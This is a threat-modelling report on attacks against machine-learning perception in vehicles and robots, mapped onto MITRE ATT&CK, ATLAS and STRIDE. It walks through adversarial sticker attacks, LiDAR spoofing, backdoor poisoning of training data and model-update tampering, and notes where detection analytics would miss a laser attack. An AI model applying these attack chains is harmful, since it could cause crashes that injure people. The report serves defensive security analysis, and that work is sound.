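# Threat modelling for machine-learning perception in cyber-physical systems with MITRE ATT&amp;CK, MITRE ATLAS and STRIDE

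## The sensing pipeline, the attack catalogues and the basics of threat modelling

Many cars, drones, warehouse robots and industrial machines now move according to how a learned model interprets camera images, laser scans and other measurements. Engineers call this chain of sensors, software and actuators (brakes, steering, motors) a cyber-physical pipeline because its computed decisions move something in the physical world. The learned model near the front of the pipeline, called the perception model, turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of objects with positions. An attacker who corrupts that description may be able to make the machine brake, swerve or fail to stop.

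Threat modelling is a structured way to work out how an adversary could make a system go wrong and what to do about it. Analysts often start from STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, or from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a newer catalogue of attacks on AI systems. STRIDE originally covered desktop and server software, and ATT&CK covered break-ins on Windows networks; neither covered vehicles. How far these tools apply to a machine that senses and moves depends on how the machine works.

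### From measurement to motion

A camera records light as a grid of pixel values. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses, times their return and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Sensor driver software packages these measurements for the detector, the perception model that outputs boxes with positions and labels such as "car" or "stop sign". A fusion and tracking step merges detections from different sensors, adds the vehicle's own position from satellite signals, and links detections across frames into objects with a speed and a heading. The planner estimates where these objects will soon be and picks a path and a speed. The controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the actuators carry them out. This cycle repeats many times a second, each time on a scene that the vehicle's own movement has changed.

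*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025; the title is security shorthand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and describes one modular architecture that self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share, with different emphases. A drone depends on its inertial sensor to stay stable, and the PX4 autopilot runs its low-level controllers at around 400 cycles a second. A car needs to know its position to within a lane, so it relies more on combining several sensors, and it also tracks and predicts other traffic.

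The order of the steps matters for security because an early error is dangerous only if it persists through the later steps and affects braking. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a laser to make a LiDAR register a car that is not there. To cause hard braking directly, the false car has to appear very close, and faking an object within about five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. It is easier to fake a moving car further away and sustain it over many frames. The tracker accepts the false car as an object, the prediction step extrapolates its path into a near collision, and the planner brakes. The later stages make this attack easier, but in other cases fusion suppresses the error because a second sensor outweighs the first. Zhang and colleagues built these chains by hand from earlier experiments and their own expertise, so the chains are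 informed judgements about what could propagate, without measured probabilities. They still show why a wrong output from one model and a system-level effect, a change in what the whole machine does, need separate evidence.

### The slower loop

A perception model keeps changing after the vehicle is sold. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a "data closed loop" in which the vehicle captures and initially screens data, servers select and label the valuable part, engineers train and validate a model on it, and the new model goes back to the vehicle. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024) distinguishes a large loop during development from another that continues after deployment through over-the-air updates.

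Much of this runs automatically. In the platforms that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes, events on the road trigger the recording, new data triggers a training job, and the job registers a candidate model in a repository. The survey recommends that operators release a new model in stages, with a way to roll it back. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts Tesla's intake at over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and describes a Waymo model that automatically flags poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. Attacking through this loop is slow and indirect, but a doctored model affects every vehicle that installs it, whereas a doctored road sign affects only the vehicles that pass it. Staged release limits the damage only if someone notices the problem in time.

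### The reference pipeline

Security analysts usually draw a system as a data flow diagram before searching it for threats. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, lists the parts of this diagram: processes (running programs), data stores (such as files and databases), data flows between them, and external entities (people or things outside the system that supply or receive data). It also adds trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that an analyst trusts to different degrees. It calls these perhaps the most subjective element, since two competent people may place them differently.

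All worked examples below use the same simplified vehicle. Its external entities are the road scene, the positioning satellites and the actuators. Its six processes are the sensor driver, the detector, fusion and tracking, the planner, the controller and the training service. Its three data stores are the training dataset, the on-vehicle model file and the event log. Twelve data flows connect these elements.

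| Flow | From | To | What it carries | Trust boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Road scene | Sensor driver | Light, laser returns, radar echoes | Physical world to sensors |
| F2 | Positioning satellites | Fusion and tracking | Radio signals that give position and time | Physical world to sensors |
| F3 | Sensor driver | Detector | Images and point clouds | None |
| F4 | Detector | Fusion and tracking | Objects with labels and positions | None |
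| F5 | Fusion and tracking | Planner | Tracked objects, the vehicle's own position | None |
| F6 | Planner | Controller | Path and speed | None |
| F7 | Controller | Actuators | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Software to actuators |
| F8 | Sensor driver | Training dataset | Recordings from the road | Vehicle to backend |
| F9 | Training dataset | Training service | Labelled examples | None |
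| F10 | Training service | Model file | A new version of the model | Vehicle to backend |
| F11 | Model file | Detector | The model's learned parameters | None |
| F12 | Fusion and tracking | Event log | A record of what the vehicle tracked | None |

The training dataset and the training service are on the maker's servers (the backend). The model file, the event log and the other five processes are on the vehicle. F8, which carries recordings out of the vehicle, and F10, which brings models in, therefore cross the same boundary in opposite directions.

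The drawing includes prediction in the planner and localization in fusion, and it does not show the people who label the training data separately from F9. It omits the map, radio links to other vehicles and the human driver. The event log has a writer but no reader, which breaks a rule of thumb in Hernan and colleagues' article that every data store should have both. In reality an investigator or the manufacturer reads the log, so an analyst who cares about evidence after a crash would have to add that reader.

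Treating the pipeline as modular is a larger simplification. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end driving models, which learn the route from sensor data to driving behaviour as a single problem, are displacing modular pipelines as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cautions that "end-to-end" has come to mean too many things, and that these systems keep internal structure but train their parts together around the final driving behaviour. In such a vehicle, F4, F5 and F6 may no longer exist as interfaces that an engineer can inspect. The flows that cross trust boundaries remain, because light still enters a lens, commands still reach the brakes, and models still arrive from a server. Conclusions about the boundaries should therefore transfer better than conclusions about the flows between detector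 and controller. There is also less evidence about attacks on end-to-end designs, which Zhang and colleagues excluded from their survey.

### Words for attacks

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), the memo that introduced STRIDE, distinguishes between "threat", "vulnerability" and "attack", which security writing uses loosely. A threat is a potential occurrence with an undesirable effect, a vulnerability is the unfortunate characteristic that makes it possible, and an attack is what a malicious person does to exploit that vulnerability. In the reference pipeline, the threat might be that the planner receives a detection of an object that does not exist. The vulnerability would be that the LiDAR cannot distinguish its own returning pulse from one sent by another source, and the attack would be someone at the roadside aiming a laser at the sensor.

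The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the most widely used vocabulary for attacks on learned models. NIST (2025) defines an evasion attack as one in which the adversary changes a trained model's input, but not the model itself, so that its output is wrong. Its road example, which enters through F1, is a set of black and white stickers that researchers put on road signs to make a sign classifier misclassify them.

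A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training, when the adversary alters part of the training data or the model itself. For example, an adversary might add pictures to the training dataset in which stop signs with a small yellow mark are labelled "speed limit". The resulting detector may perform normally in every test and fail only when a marked sign appears. NIST calls this backdoor poisoning and notes that it is the only class of attack in the literature that requires control over both the training data and the run-time data. In the reference pipeline, the adversary would need to reach F8 or F9 months before needing to reach F1.

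Sensor attacks, such as the laser aimed at the LiDAR, interfere with the physical measurement itself through light, laser pulses, radio or sound. A camera accurately records a sign altered with a sticker, whereas after a sensor attack the data are already false when the device driver passes them to the detector. The distinction matters for defence, because checking the sensor's health does not help against the sticker, but some attacks are hard to classify. A projector that throws a pattern onto a road sign changes the scene but does so with light, so it arguably fits either category.

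Threat models also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, a black-box attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. A thief who copies the model file from a parked car is a gray-box attacker by NIST's general definition, which includes the training data in "full knowledge". The same thief is a white-box attacker by the narrower definition in NIST's discussion of evasion, which requires knowledge of only the model's architecture and parameters. Readers comparing experiments should check which definition a paper uses.

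NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. That figure assumes an interface that answers each query, but an outsider can observe only a passing car's visible behaviour. The outsider would more plausibly prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the car's model. NIST reports that attacks often transfer between models with similar decision boundaries.

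### Where the three tools came from

STRIDE is the oldest of the three frameworks. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published their memo on it in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999, and according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, the memo stayed out of public view for more than a decade. People outside Microsoft learned of the method through later articles, including one by Hernan and colleagues that Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* dates to 2006. That article pairs each threat type with the security property it violates.

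| Threat type | Plain meaning | Property it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing for another person or component | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable or unusable | Availability |
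| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorization |

Replacing the model file on its way to the vehicle, on F10, is tampering. Other cases are harder to classify, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the categories overlap a great deal and do not form a rigorous classification. An observation in the 1999 memo matters more for vehicles. The memo notes that most software security took physical security, meaning locked server rooms, for granted, though that assumption was already weakening. A car's sensors face the public street, so the assumption does not hold at the start of F1.

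ATT&CK grew out of exercises that MITRE ran on a monitored part of its own network, with one team playing intruders and another playing defenders. In 2013 the observers noticed that the intruding team was not behaving like real adversaries, but they had no common language to explain the difference, as the project's leader recounts in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital* (2023). MITRE responded by listing intrusion techniques in a spreadsheet. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, date the first model to September 2013 and the public release to May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE added versions for mobile devices in 2017 and industrial control systems in 2020.

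A tactic is the adversary's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of reaching it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an intruder who wants credentials (the tactic) and gets them by dumping stored passwords from an operating system (the technique). Dumping them from one particular Windows store is a sub-technique. An intruder trying to reach the training service might well steal credentials first. MITRE draws ATT&CK's entries mainly from public incident reports, plus some research on methods close to what adversaries already do. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, and think it unrealistic to cover every technique.

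ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released on 22 October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports a survey in which 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The designers copied ATT&CK's structure so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework, and seeded the matrix with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production systems. The present name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, came with version 2.0 in spring 2021, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. In 2024 MITRE and its industry partners started the Secure AI project to extend ATLAS.

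With STRIDE, an analyst worried about a malicious model update starts from the diagram and asks what could go wrong at F10, whether or not anyone has ever done it. ATT&CK describes how intruders have stolen credentials and moved through networks like the one that houses the training service. ATLAS describes what attackers or researchers have done to a learned model once they could reach it. A STRIDE analysis can therefore include a threat that nobody has yet carried out and that has no entry in ATT&CK, but it doesn't indicate whether a real adversary would attempt it.

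## What ATT&amp;CK and related matrices cover in a sensing pipeline

By design, ATT&CK omits threats that nobody has carried out. MITRE's *Contribute*, its page for suggesting entries, rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory-only proofs of concept, and methods that only red teams (testers who play the attacker) have used. MITRE still draws on some published research, on the grounds that real intruders often adopt new methods quickly, so it presumably decides case by case. An attack that puts stickers on a stop sign is unlikely to qualify under either the rule or the exception, because it resembles nothing that intruders commonly do.

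A missing entry therefore means MITRE had no public report of real use that it judged worth adding, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the attack would work.

### What v20 contains

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. Its *Updates* (2026) for that month lists this as the current version, with one small follow-up, v20.1. Two of the ATT&CK matrices matter for the reference pipeline. The enterprise matrix covers office networks, servers and cloud services. The industrial matrix, ATT&CK for ICS (industrial control systems), covers the equipment that runs pumps, circuit breakers and production lines.

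| | Enterprise, v19 | Enterprise, v20 | Industrial, v19 | Industrial, v20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Techniques | 222 | 227 | 79 | 78 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 | 18 | 26 |
| Campaigns | 56 | 57 | 8 | 10 |
| Detection strategies | 697 | 703 | 97 | 106 |
| Analytics | 1,758 | 1,770 | 96 | 302 |

An analytic describes what a defender should look for in logs or network traffic. The number of industrial analytics more than tripled within six months. A detection strategy groups the analytics for one technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), detection strategies replaced the older detection notes in ATT&CK v18.

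Names in the industrial matrix have also changed. MITRE first added sub-techniques to it in v19, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April lists nine older entries that were revoked and replaced with sub-techniques. "Spoof Reporting Message", for example, is now "Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message", so a threat model from 2025 may cite a name that no longer exists. MITRE deprecated further industrial techniques in v20, so identifiers copied from v19 are worth checking against the v20 changelog.

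The new release also adds AI-related techniques to the enterprise matrix. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) mentions prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text that a language model reads) and the use of AI agents to carry data out of an organisation. These additions could matter to a carmaker whose engineers use such agents on the training servers, but they don't describe a detector mistaking one road sign for another.

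### The backend and the update path

ATT&CK fits the training service fairly well because the service runs on ordinary servers. An intruder needs a way in, an account and access to the training data or software, and the enterprise matrix covers these steps much as it would for a bank. Its long-standing Data Manipulation technique, which involves altering stored or transmitted data to influence an outcome, covers editing the labels on F9.

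Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* describes a newer ATT&CK entry, Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677), which covers attackers who tamper with automated build-and-release systems through configuration files, build scripts or proposed code changes. If training runs automatically, one altered script could queue a compromised model for release.

T1677 concerns the instructions that a build system carries out, so it doesn't cover mislabelled pictures. The training job can run exactly as its engineers wrote it and still produce a poisoned model. F8 fits the enterprise matrix even less well, because someone who puts marked signs beside roads that the fleet records can get chosen images into the dataset without entering any computer. Making the labels false would still take an intruder or a labelling mistake. The matrix describes how people get into the backend much better than it describes what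 bad data does to a model.

F10 carries the new model to the vehicle, and the closest industrial entry is Modify Firmware (T1693). MITRE's *Modify Firmware* (2026) defines firmware as low-level software embedded in hardware. A file of learned parameters fits this definition only loosely, but the attack route is the same. An adversary uses the built-in update function, perhaps after compromising a supplier, to install a malicious version. The recommended defences also apply. The device should accept only firmware signed by the vendor, and the operator should compare the file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with that of a trusted copy.

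These checks would detect a model file swapped in transit but not poisoning on F8 or F9, because the maker itself would then sign the poisoned model and publish its hash as the trusted one.

### The control side

The industrial matrix has several entries for false information and false commands inside a machine. The table gives the closest entry for each flow on the vehicle. "Release" means the release that the entry's wording comes from.

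| Flow | Closest industrial entry | Release | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, road scene to sensor driver | None | v19 | No technique names the scene or the physical measurement |
| F2, satellites to fusion | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message (T1692.002) | v20 | By analogy, for forged signals |
| F3, sensor driver to detector | Manipulate I/O Image (T0835) | v19 | For an intruder already on the vehicle |
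| F4, detector to fusion | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message (T1692.002) | v20 | For a forged list of objects |
| F5, fusion to planner | Manipulation of View (T0832) | v19 | For the result, whatever the cause |
| F6, planner to controller | Modify Parameter (T0836) | v20 | For an altered path or speed |
| F7, controller to actuators | Unauthorized Message: Command Message (T1692.001) | v20 | Close |
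| F10 and F11, model file | Modify Firmware (T1693) | v20 | By analogy |
| F12, fusion to event log | Indicator Removal on Host (T0872) | v19 | For deleting or altering the record afterwards |

The fit is best at F7. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) includes command messages that tell a device to act outside its intended function, or when the conditions for acting are absent. An intruder on the vehicle's internal network would be sending such a message by issuing a brake command in the controller's place. At F6 the intruder might instead alter the speed that the planner passes on. MITRE's *Modify Parameter* (2020), which MITRE revised for v20, covers changes to the values that tell a device how far or how long to act. One of its recorded examples is malware that can alter motor drive settings.

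Manipulation of Control (T0831) is the broader entry for the result, in which the adversary has altered the physical process. Its examples include a student in Łódź, Poland, who replayed tram signals. According to MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020), four trams derailed and twelve people were hurt in the emergency stops. The matrix can therefore cover vehicles, but the student sent false commands to the tracks, which is an F7 attack, and did not present anything false to a sensor.

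In MITRE's technique list, Loss of Safety (T0880) applies when an adversary compromises a safety system, meaning equipment whose only purpose is to make a process fail in a predetermined safe way. The label therefore doesn't cover every attack that makes a car dangerous. It fits an intruder who disables a car's separate emergency-braking unit. It fits a sticker that hides a stop sign from the main detector only if the emergency braking relies on the same detector and fails with it. An analyst has to know how the manufacturer built the safety function to decide whether T0880 applies, because the outcome on the road doesn't settle it.

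### Nothing for the road scene

No technique in v19 of the industrial matrix involves deceiving a healthy sensor by changing what is in front of it, even though sensors fall within the matrix's scope. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) places the matrix's focus on levels 0 to 2 of the Purdue model, a standard way of layering an industrial plant. Level 0 is the physical process with its sensors and actuators, level 1 is the controllers, and level 2 is the supervision of a plant area.

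F2 comes closer, because someone who broadcasts forged positioning signals poses as a legitimate sender and supplies false data, roughly as an unauthorized reporting message does. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) gives the Maroochy water breach as its recorded example, where an adversary used a two-way radio to send false data to pumping stations and a central computer. Jamming would be closer to Block Communications (T1695). Its text mentions satellite links, but its three sub-techniques cover serial cables, Ethernet and Wi-Fi, and the technique concerns command and reporting messages between devices, not positioning broadcasts.

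Manipulate I/O Image seems to match F3 in its effect but not in the access it requires. In each cycle, an industrial controller reads all its inputs into a table, runs its program on the stored values and writes the results to its outputs. An adversary who overwrites the table makes a correct program act on false inputs. Overwriting a camera frame in memory before the detector reads it would have the same effect. To do this, the adversary must already be on the vehicle's computer, whereas the person with the sticker never touches the car.

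### Can "Manipulation of View" cover a deceived detector?

If someone at the roadside aims a laser at the LiDAR and makes the detector report a car that does not exist, the planner has a wrong picture of the road. Manipulation of View seems to describe this, and analysts will probably try that label first.

MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers false information reported to "operators or controllers", which could arguably include an automated planner, since a planner is similar to a controller. The rest of the entry concerns people, specifically operators who issue harmful commands because their displays mislead them and managers who make bad decisions based on inaccurate data.

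Stretching the ATT&CK entry to cover sensing provides a recognised name for a system whose reported data don't match the actual condition of the process. It also provides a useful defence, since MITRE recommends a separate communications channel for checking the data on the main one. In a vehicle, fusion with a second kind of sensor can do some of that checking. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a real precedent for the entry because it replayed old process inputs while the machinery did something else.

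But the label does not show how the false picture came about. MITRE files T0832 under Impact, the tactic for what an adversary finally does to the plant, so an analyst would record the same label whether someone hacked the fusion computer or stuck tape on a sign. These attacks need different defences. The entry's first recommended mitigation, authenticating messages with codes or digital signatures, works against forged data on F4 or F5. It does not stop the laser attack, because the detector itself sends the false content with a valid signature.

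The same problem affects ATT&CK's detection content, which should be the most useful part to reuse. One v20 analytic for reporting messages looks for cases where a device's reading differs from an independent measurement and the device's network address doesn't match its enrolled hardware. The comparison of readings is what a defender of the reference pipeline would want, but the deceived LiDAR has the correct address and so doesn't meet the second condition. To spare plant operators false alarms, MITRE also adds a filter to this and the other v20 analytics for reporting messages. The filter allows an alert only if the action comes from a source not authorised for that target and function, and also either falls outside an approved maintenance window or lacks a matching change record. Applied literally to the laser attack, the filter would suppress the alert, because the false detection comes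 from the authorised detector during normal operation.

Modify Parameter has a similar weakness later in the pipeline. Its analytic for control traffic checks for values outside the documented safe range or writes from unapproved senders. If the planner brakes for a car that isn't there, neither check catches the command, because it comes from an approved sender and the safe range has to include hard braking for real emergencies.

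As of v19, MITRE had no detection for Manipulation of View, and its *Detection of Manipulation of View* (2025), revised in May 2026, states that no standard method exists. The time available also differs, since a plant operator with a misleading display may have minutes to telephone a colleague at the pump, while the planner acts on the next cycle.

Analysts can still use T0832 to label the consequence at F5 if they record the cause separately. Used alone, the label would lead a team towards encrypting and signing traffic that nobody had tampered with.

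### Matrices for embedded devices and vehicles

MITRE's Embedded Systems Threat Matrix keeps the general layout of ATT&CK but covers the specialised computers built into larger equipment. It also includes theoretical techniques, so an analyst can record an attack on sensor input before any adversary has tried it. As a result, readers cannot assume that somebody has used a listed technique. ATLAS addresses this problem by grading the evidence behind each technique.

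EMB3D, which MITRE and several industry partners released publicly in 2024, starts from the device instead of the adversary's goals. The analyst lists the device's properties under hardware, system software, application software and networking. EMB3D maps each property to the threats it makes possible, and each threat to mitigations. A debugging port or an update mechanism on the vehicle's computer would lead quickly to threats against F10 and F11. EMB3D includes threats from proofs of concept and theoretical research as well as those seen in the field, so its inclusion rule would not exclude a sensor attack. Its structure is a more likely obstacle, because the headings describe what the device is made of. A doctored road sign uses no port, bug or network service, so F1 has no obvious place under them.

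The Automotive Threat Matrix comes from Auto-ISAC, the car industry's organisation for sharing security information. It takes tactic columns from ATT&CK and adds vehicle-specific ones, including Manipulate Environment and Affect Vehicle Function. Attacks through F1 and F2 fit naturally under Manipulate Environment, since the adversary alters the vehicle's surroundings without first having to break into the vehicle. The industrial matrix has no such tactic. Affect Vehicle Function describes the outcome by what the car does, so it suits a false braking event better than an entry written for chemical plants. Because a tactic is only a goal, an analyst who writes "Manipulate Environment" still has to say whether the adversary altered the sign, the light reaching the camera or the radio signal, each of which calls for a different defence.

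ATT&CK's strict inclusion rule would be hard to apply to vehicles. Much of the public knowledge about hacking cars comes from researchers who took one apart and reported what they found, and a car matrix that excluded their work would have few entries. ATT&CK can be strict because companies regularly publish reports on intrusions into their networks.

### Whether to reuse ATT&CK or build something separate

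People who favour reusing ATT&CK point first to the shared language. The staff who would investigate a break-in at the training service already describe intrusions in ATT&CK's terms. An attacker may well start at that service and end on the vehicle, and a single catalogue lets staff follow the whole attack. ATT&CK v20 also links its techniques to 182 named adversary groups and 61 campaigns, so a defender can see who has used a technique and against whom.

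That record is much less useful at the front of the pipeline. If an analyst files a sticker attack under Manipulation of View, the entry's examples are Industroyer and Stuxnet, two pieces of malware that interfered with industrial control equipment. Neither helps estimate how often people will tamper with road signs, but the label would make the malware's history of real use look like evidence about sticker attacks.

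Detection content raises the same doubt. *Blog Posts* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, summarise a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows, the oldest part of ATT&CK. The study found that a rule's mapping to ATT&CK does not by itself show how deep or good the detection is. A second study, of the intruder group Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage of techniques can mask gaps. A coverage chart that marks T1692.002 as covered would be even more misleading in a vehicle, because the underlying analytic checks the sender, which the attack does not change.

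ATT&CK's own history offers a good precedent for a separate perception matrix. MITRE built the industrial matrix because the enterprise one did not suit control systems, and a supporter in MITRE's launch announcement welcomed it as a place to work out how industrial intrusions differ from those in office networks. One could similarly argue that attacks on perception differ from both, because the adversary can act without breaking into any computer, and every message inside the vehicle can be genuine.

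The industrial matrix is a limited precedent for a perception matrix. It could draw on real attacks such as Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, while a perception matrix would have to rely mostly on experiments. People would also have to keep it current. MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year, and v19 alone renamed or merged enough entries to break references in older threat models. Each additional catalogue adds to this work, because someone has to maintain both the catalogue and its links to the others.

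A middle position is to use ATT&CK loosely and write down the details. The industrial matrix is already abstract because it must cover many industries, devices and protocols. Industrial Cyber's *CISA MITRE ATT&CK for ICS focuses on adversarial tactics, techniques* reports guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that analysts who map an attack to this matrix must include the relevant procedure and context. An analyst following this guidance would write "T0832, caused by a laser aimed at the LiDAR from the roadside" and lose little information. This works only if everyone keeps the description after the identifier. Software that counts or compares threat models by identifier will drop it and treat the laser attack and a hacked fusion computer as the same entry.

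Much of this disagreement depends on the catalogue's purpose. A team deciding where to spend money next quarter has reason to prefer observed behaviour, and ATT&CK documents a good deal of it for F5 to F10. But a team designing a vehicle that will be on the road for fifteen years has to plan for attacks on F1 before any are recorded, so it needs a catalogue that accepts research evidence. It should treat ATT&CK's lack of entries for F1 as a result of MITRE's inclusion rule.

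## What ATLAS covers and leaves out for perception models

ATLAS includes attacks demonstrated in research as well as real intrusions, so it can describe attacks on F1 that ATT&CK leaves out. Its main entry for these attacks is Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), in which an adversary influences a model by changing what its sensors record. This single entry covers a sticker on a stop sign, a laser aimed at a LiDAR and a projector pointed at the road. ATLAS describes the attacker's steps in some detail up to the point where the detector makes an error, but it is vague about which sensor the attacker used and has almost nothing on what the vehicle does next.

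### The July 2026 release

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a structured data file. The July totals below come from counting the entries in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), release 2026.07. The September totals are MITRE's own figures for that month's release.

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 37 |

The September totals seem to omit the 15 entries that MITRE added that month. The July file has 127 techniques and sub-techniques dated 30 September 2025 or earlier, but the table lists 112. Growth since the September release is therefore probably closer to 51 entries than 66.

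ATLAS also had 33 case studies in September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the Secure AI project with adding more than 20 by April 2026, though the 33 may already include some of these. They also report that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so any total soon goes out of date.

Four fields in the ATLAS file matter most to an analyst. The first is the tactic, which means the same as in ATT&CK. Fourteen of the 16 tactics have an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two are AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a substitute model, and AI Model Access. MITRE defines model access broadly enough to include access to the physical place where the system collects its data, so anyone standing beside the road has some access to the detector. This is a sensible way to think about F1, and it has no equivalent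 in ATT&CK's enterprise matrix.

The platform field gives the kind of system a technique applies to, and it has only four values. Predictive AI means models that classify or estimate, such as the detector. Generative AI means models that produce text or images. Agentic AI means systems that choose actions and use software tools, usually built on a language model, and Enterprise means ordinary computer systems. There is no value for vehicles, robots, embedded devices or other physical systems.

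The third field, the maturity grade, records the evidence behind a technique. MITRE grades a technique feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In the July file, 18 techniques and sub-techniques are feasible, 92 are demonstrated and 68 are realized. Although ATLAS accepts techniques shown only in research, they make up only about a tenth of the catalogue.

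The last field is a link to ATT&CK, which 37 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques have, always to the enterprise matrix. An analyst can use these links to follow an intruder through the training service, but has to manually connect an attack that deceives a detector to the industrial entries for false messages and brake commands.

### Entries that apply to the reference pipeline

The table lists the entries that matter most for a perception model. "All AI" means the entry has the predictive, generative and agentic labels.

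| Entry | What the adversary does | Platform | Grade | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Influences the model through the place where its data come from | All AI | Demonstrated | F1 |
| Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) | Buys or makes stickers, disguises, decoys, or tools that disturb sensors | Enterprise | Demonstrated | Before the attack, for use at F1 |
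| Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Modifies an input so that the model produces the desired effect | Predictive AI | Realized | Prepared outside, enters at F1 or F3 |
| Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Keeps the model from correctly identifying what is in the data | Predictive AI | Realized | Detector, wrong output on F4 |
| Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Degrades performance with adversarial inputs so that people lose confidence over time | All AI | Realized | Detector, repeated errors on F4 |
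| Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | Overloads the system with requests or costly inputs | All AI | Demonstrated | Detector, late or missing output on F4 |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Alters samples, labels or the way data are gathered | All AI | Realized | F8 and F9 |
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Alters the model or the components packaged with it | All AI | Realized | F10, F11 and the model file |
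| External Harms (AML.T0048) | Uses a victim's system to cause harm outside it | All four | Realized | Beyond F7, on the road |

Suppose an attacker wants the reference vehicle to misread a particular stop sign but cannot query its detector. They obtain a similar model (Create Proxy AI Model, AML.T0005) and design a pattern that fools it, hoping the real detector will fail in the same way. They test the pattern on the proxy (Verify Attack, AML.T0042), print it as a sticker (Physical Countermeasures) and put it on the sign (Physical Environment Access). The detector then reports the wrong sign on F4 (Evade AI Model). ATLAS has an entry for each of these steps, but the industrial matrix has none for the steps before the false report.

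MITRE notes under Verify Attack that an adversary can check an attack once and then use it on many devices that run copies of the same model. A vehicle fleet is such a case. A defender watching the fleet might see nothing until the sticker is on the sign, because the attacker does all the preparation on their own computer.

Craft Adversarial Data has five sub-techniques, which differ mainly in what the attacker needs. White-Box Optimization requires full access to the model, and Black-Box Optimization requires an interface that the attacker can query, which F1 does not offer. Black-Box Transfer uses a substitute model, as in the example above. Manual Modification relies on trial and error guided by what the attacker knows. Insert Backdoor Trigger works only on a model that the attacker has already poisoned, so the attack must begin on F9 or F10.

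The laser attack on the LiDAR doesn't fit ATLAS as well. Physical Countermeasures mentions laser pointers as tools to "disrupt or degrade" sensors, which describes blinding a sensor better than feeding it a false car. Physical Environment Access applies, since the attacker changes the data during collection. Evade AI Model fits poorly because it covers stopping a model from correctly identifying the contents of its data. After the laser attack, the point cloud contains a car-shaped cluster of points where there is no car, and the detector is working as designed when it labels that cluster as a car.

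Many analysts would probably interpret Evade AI Model broadly enough to cover this. The closest wording for extra objects is in Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), where the adversary increases the number of detections, but the harm described there is that human analysts waste time reviewing them. A planner does not review detections, and one false car may be enough to make it brake.

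Satellite positioning (F2) feeds the fusion and tracking process, which may be conventional software with no learned model. If so, forging the positioning signal is not an attack on an AI system and is outside the scope of ATLAS. If the maker replaces that process with a learned one, Physical Environment Access applies to the same attack.

### Poisoned data and altered models

ATLAS covers what ATT&CK leaves out on F8 and F9. Its Training Data Poisoning entry covers altered labels and manipulated data collection, and mentions backdoors that a specific input later activates. Placing marked signs beside roads that the fleet records manipulates data collection, so the entry applies even if the attacker never breaks into a computer. As before, the false labels would have to come from another source.

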